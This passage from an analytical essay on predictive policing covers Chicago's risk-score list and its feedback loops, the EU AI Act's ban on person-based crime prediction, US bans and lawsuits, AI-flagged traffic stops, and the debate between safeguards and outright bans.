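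Suppose a man has 10 points for a gang affiliation and a handgun arrest. If officers stop him five times because of the bulletin, he has 15 points, as many as if he were also on parole, even if he has done nothing in the meantime. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork with the department, pointed out at the workshop that each stop raised both the score and the chance of another stop. This feedback loop involved no machine learning, and the department could have removed it by deleting one line of the formula. How much the loop shaped the list is uncertain, because a 2019 audit found that officers had assigned points inconsistently and that some people on the list had no points.

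### The audit and the end of the list

In a review published in January 2020, Chicago's inspector general found that people kept their scores even after four years without an arrest, and new arrestees had none, because the scores had gone so long without an update. Many officers also misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or their associates, but the department's data listed 16.3% as confirmed gang members.

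The inspector general also raised concerns about how the models treated arrests. People who received a custom notification because of their score could face harsher charges the next time police arrested them, even if they had no convictions. He recommended that any future model distinguish between arrests and convictions. This would help people who were wrongly arrested, but it wouldn't remove the effect of uneven policing on who gets caught.

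The department had already stopped using the models on 1 November 2019. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* attributes the decision to the inspector general's findings, but the timing suggests that money mattered at least as much. The police told his office in August 2019 that they would end the programme, and the federal grant ran out on 30 September. They had no plan to pay for the models afterwards and had never received the algorithm from the university. They continued the custom notification visits but chose people in other ways.

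### What the EU has banned

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using an AI system to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person from personal data. Characteristics can include nationality, address, debts or type of car. The ban doesn't apply to software that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime if the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to that crime.

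Because the ban contains the word "solely", a developer might try to escape it by adding a token input of another kind. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* therefore require any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". They give the example of a tool that rates children as likely offenders because of their siblings' or friends' risk levels, which would probably be illegal. The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

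The EU has banned only some person-based predictive policing, though Hollywood told the workshop that it had banned the practice. It is hard to say whether the ban would have covered Chicago's list. The first version rated people by their links to others, much like the tool for children, but it predicted who would be killed, and the ban covers only predictions of who will commit a crime. The later versions did predict offenders, but they used the person's own arrests for violence and weapons, which a police force could argue are objective facts. A critic could answer that an old arrest isn't linked to any new crime and may never have led to a conviction.

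The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, because they don't assess individuals. The Commission's examples include software that rates areas by past crime to help police decide where to patrol, which fits PredPol. The ban does cover a system that uses an area's score to rate the people who live there. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that historical crime data can reinforce bias, but the ban doesn't address the loop in which patrols produce the records that guide later patrols.

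The ban does not cover person-based systems when a human assessment already rests on facts about a crime. These systems count as high-risk and will have to meet requirements such as oversight by trained staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed those requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. It left the original bans in place and added two more, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

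Regulators have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but none had announced any action by early 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. The series also describes a case in which Dutch authorities did act. The probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. An investigation found that the tool misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it.

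### American bans, lawsuits and traffic stops

In the United States, many of the limits have come from cities, lawsuits and police departments. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and Oakland followed in 2021. Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime.

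A lawsuit ended a programme in Pasco County, Florida, that used an algorithm to list likely future offenders, including minors. The sheriff's office sent deputies to visit them repeatedly, often at night. In 2024 it settled with four residents for $105,000, admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights, and agreed never to run such a programme again. The settlement covers only forecasts about people in one county. The residents who sued knew that deputies were targeting them, but someone living on a street with too many patrols may never learn that software sent the officers there.

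Police and border agents have begun to use software that picks out drivers. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, cites an Associated Press investigation of the US Border Patrol, which scans records from licence-plate cameras, flags vehicles whose travel patterns look suspicious, and has officers pull them over. Similar stops have taken place in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, reported for the American Civil Liberties Union that Flock, which runs a national network of such cameras, has also begun to offer police an analysis of suspicious movements.

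These systems could also create a feedback loop, because police learn what is in a car only if they stop it. If the software were trained on successful searches, its training data would include nothing about the drivers it never flagged. There is no public information on whether any of these systems is trained this way.

A loop of this kind would also be very hard to detect, because officers often give another reason for the stop. Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025) describes a Texas driver whom a deputy pulled over for drifting out of his lane, though dashcam footage showed that he hadn't. Officers held him for more than an hour and searched his truck, but found nothing. If software prompted such a stop and the officer recorded it as a traffic offence, an auditor couldn't tell that the entry came from a forecast.

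### Safeguards or a ban?

R Street, an American think tank, argued in July 2026 that police should "adopt with caution", using forecasting software only with independent validation, published methods, regular bias audits and a human making the final decision. It prefers open methods, such as risk terrain modelling, to commercial products. Risk terrain modelling predicts crime from features of a place, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it relies less directly on where police have recorded crime before. But analysts still use past crimes to work out which features matter, so skewed records can affect these forecasts too.

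To support forecasts about people, R Street cites focused deterrence, in which police and community groups warn the people at highest risk and offer them help. A review of 24 studies found noteworthy reductions in crime in 19 of them. This is good evidence for combining warnings with help but weak evidence for prediction software, because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, these programmes relied on the knowledge of police and community members to choose people, not on predictive analytics.

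There is also an argument for using software to choose people for such lists. In Philadelphia, an algorithm identified the people most likely to cause serious harm better than police officers and analysts did. Officers will make such judgements anyway, and Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police asked the National Academies' workshop whether it was better to make them in their heads or with a formula that others can inspect.

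The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson was much more critical at the same workshop. He said that the Chicago and Los Angeles programmes had failed in both design and practice, and that using arrests and stops as inputs adds to the power police already have. He didn't object to calculating risk, but argued that if a model can identify people who are likely to get shot, community organisations might make better use of it than police would. That fits Chicago's experience, where police treated likely victims as suspects. Ferguson also wanted to keep risk scores out of any decision about whether officers have legal grounds to stop someone.

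Chicago's experience is a reason to doubt that human judgement is an adequate safeguard. People made every decision there, from changing the list to choosing whom to visit, and many of them didn't understand the scores. The department also left four versions of the model unevaluated, even though a federal grant was partly meant to pay for evaluation. R Street's conditions are sensible, but a city would need some way to stop a department from using software that hasn't met them.

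A ban is easier to enforce, but it doesn't correct the records. A department that gives up PredPol can still draw a hot-spot map from the same data, and simulations suggest that map may be no fairer. A ban on rating people would remove a more specific harm, since nobody could be stopped or prosecuted more harshly because of a score.

Better evidence on what happens after a department gives up its software would help to settle this. Neither R Street's review nor the workshop session on forecasts about people cites any measurement of how patrols, stops or racial disparities changed afterwards. Jabri's study comes closest, because it followed boxes that officers no longer received, but the department it covered was still using PredPol.

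A researcher could use Chicago's records to test whether the risk scores led police to contact people. The test would compare police contacts with people just above and just below the cut-off for the highest risk tier, before and after November 2019. If contacts fell more for people above the cut-off, the scores had probably been prompting them. The usable period after that date is short, because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted policing about four months later, and the continuing visits could hide part of the effect.
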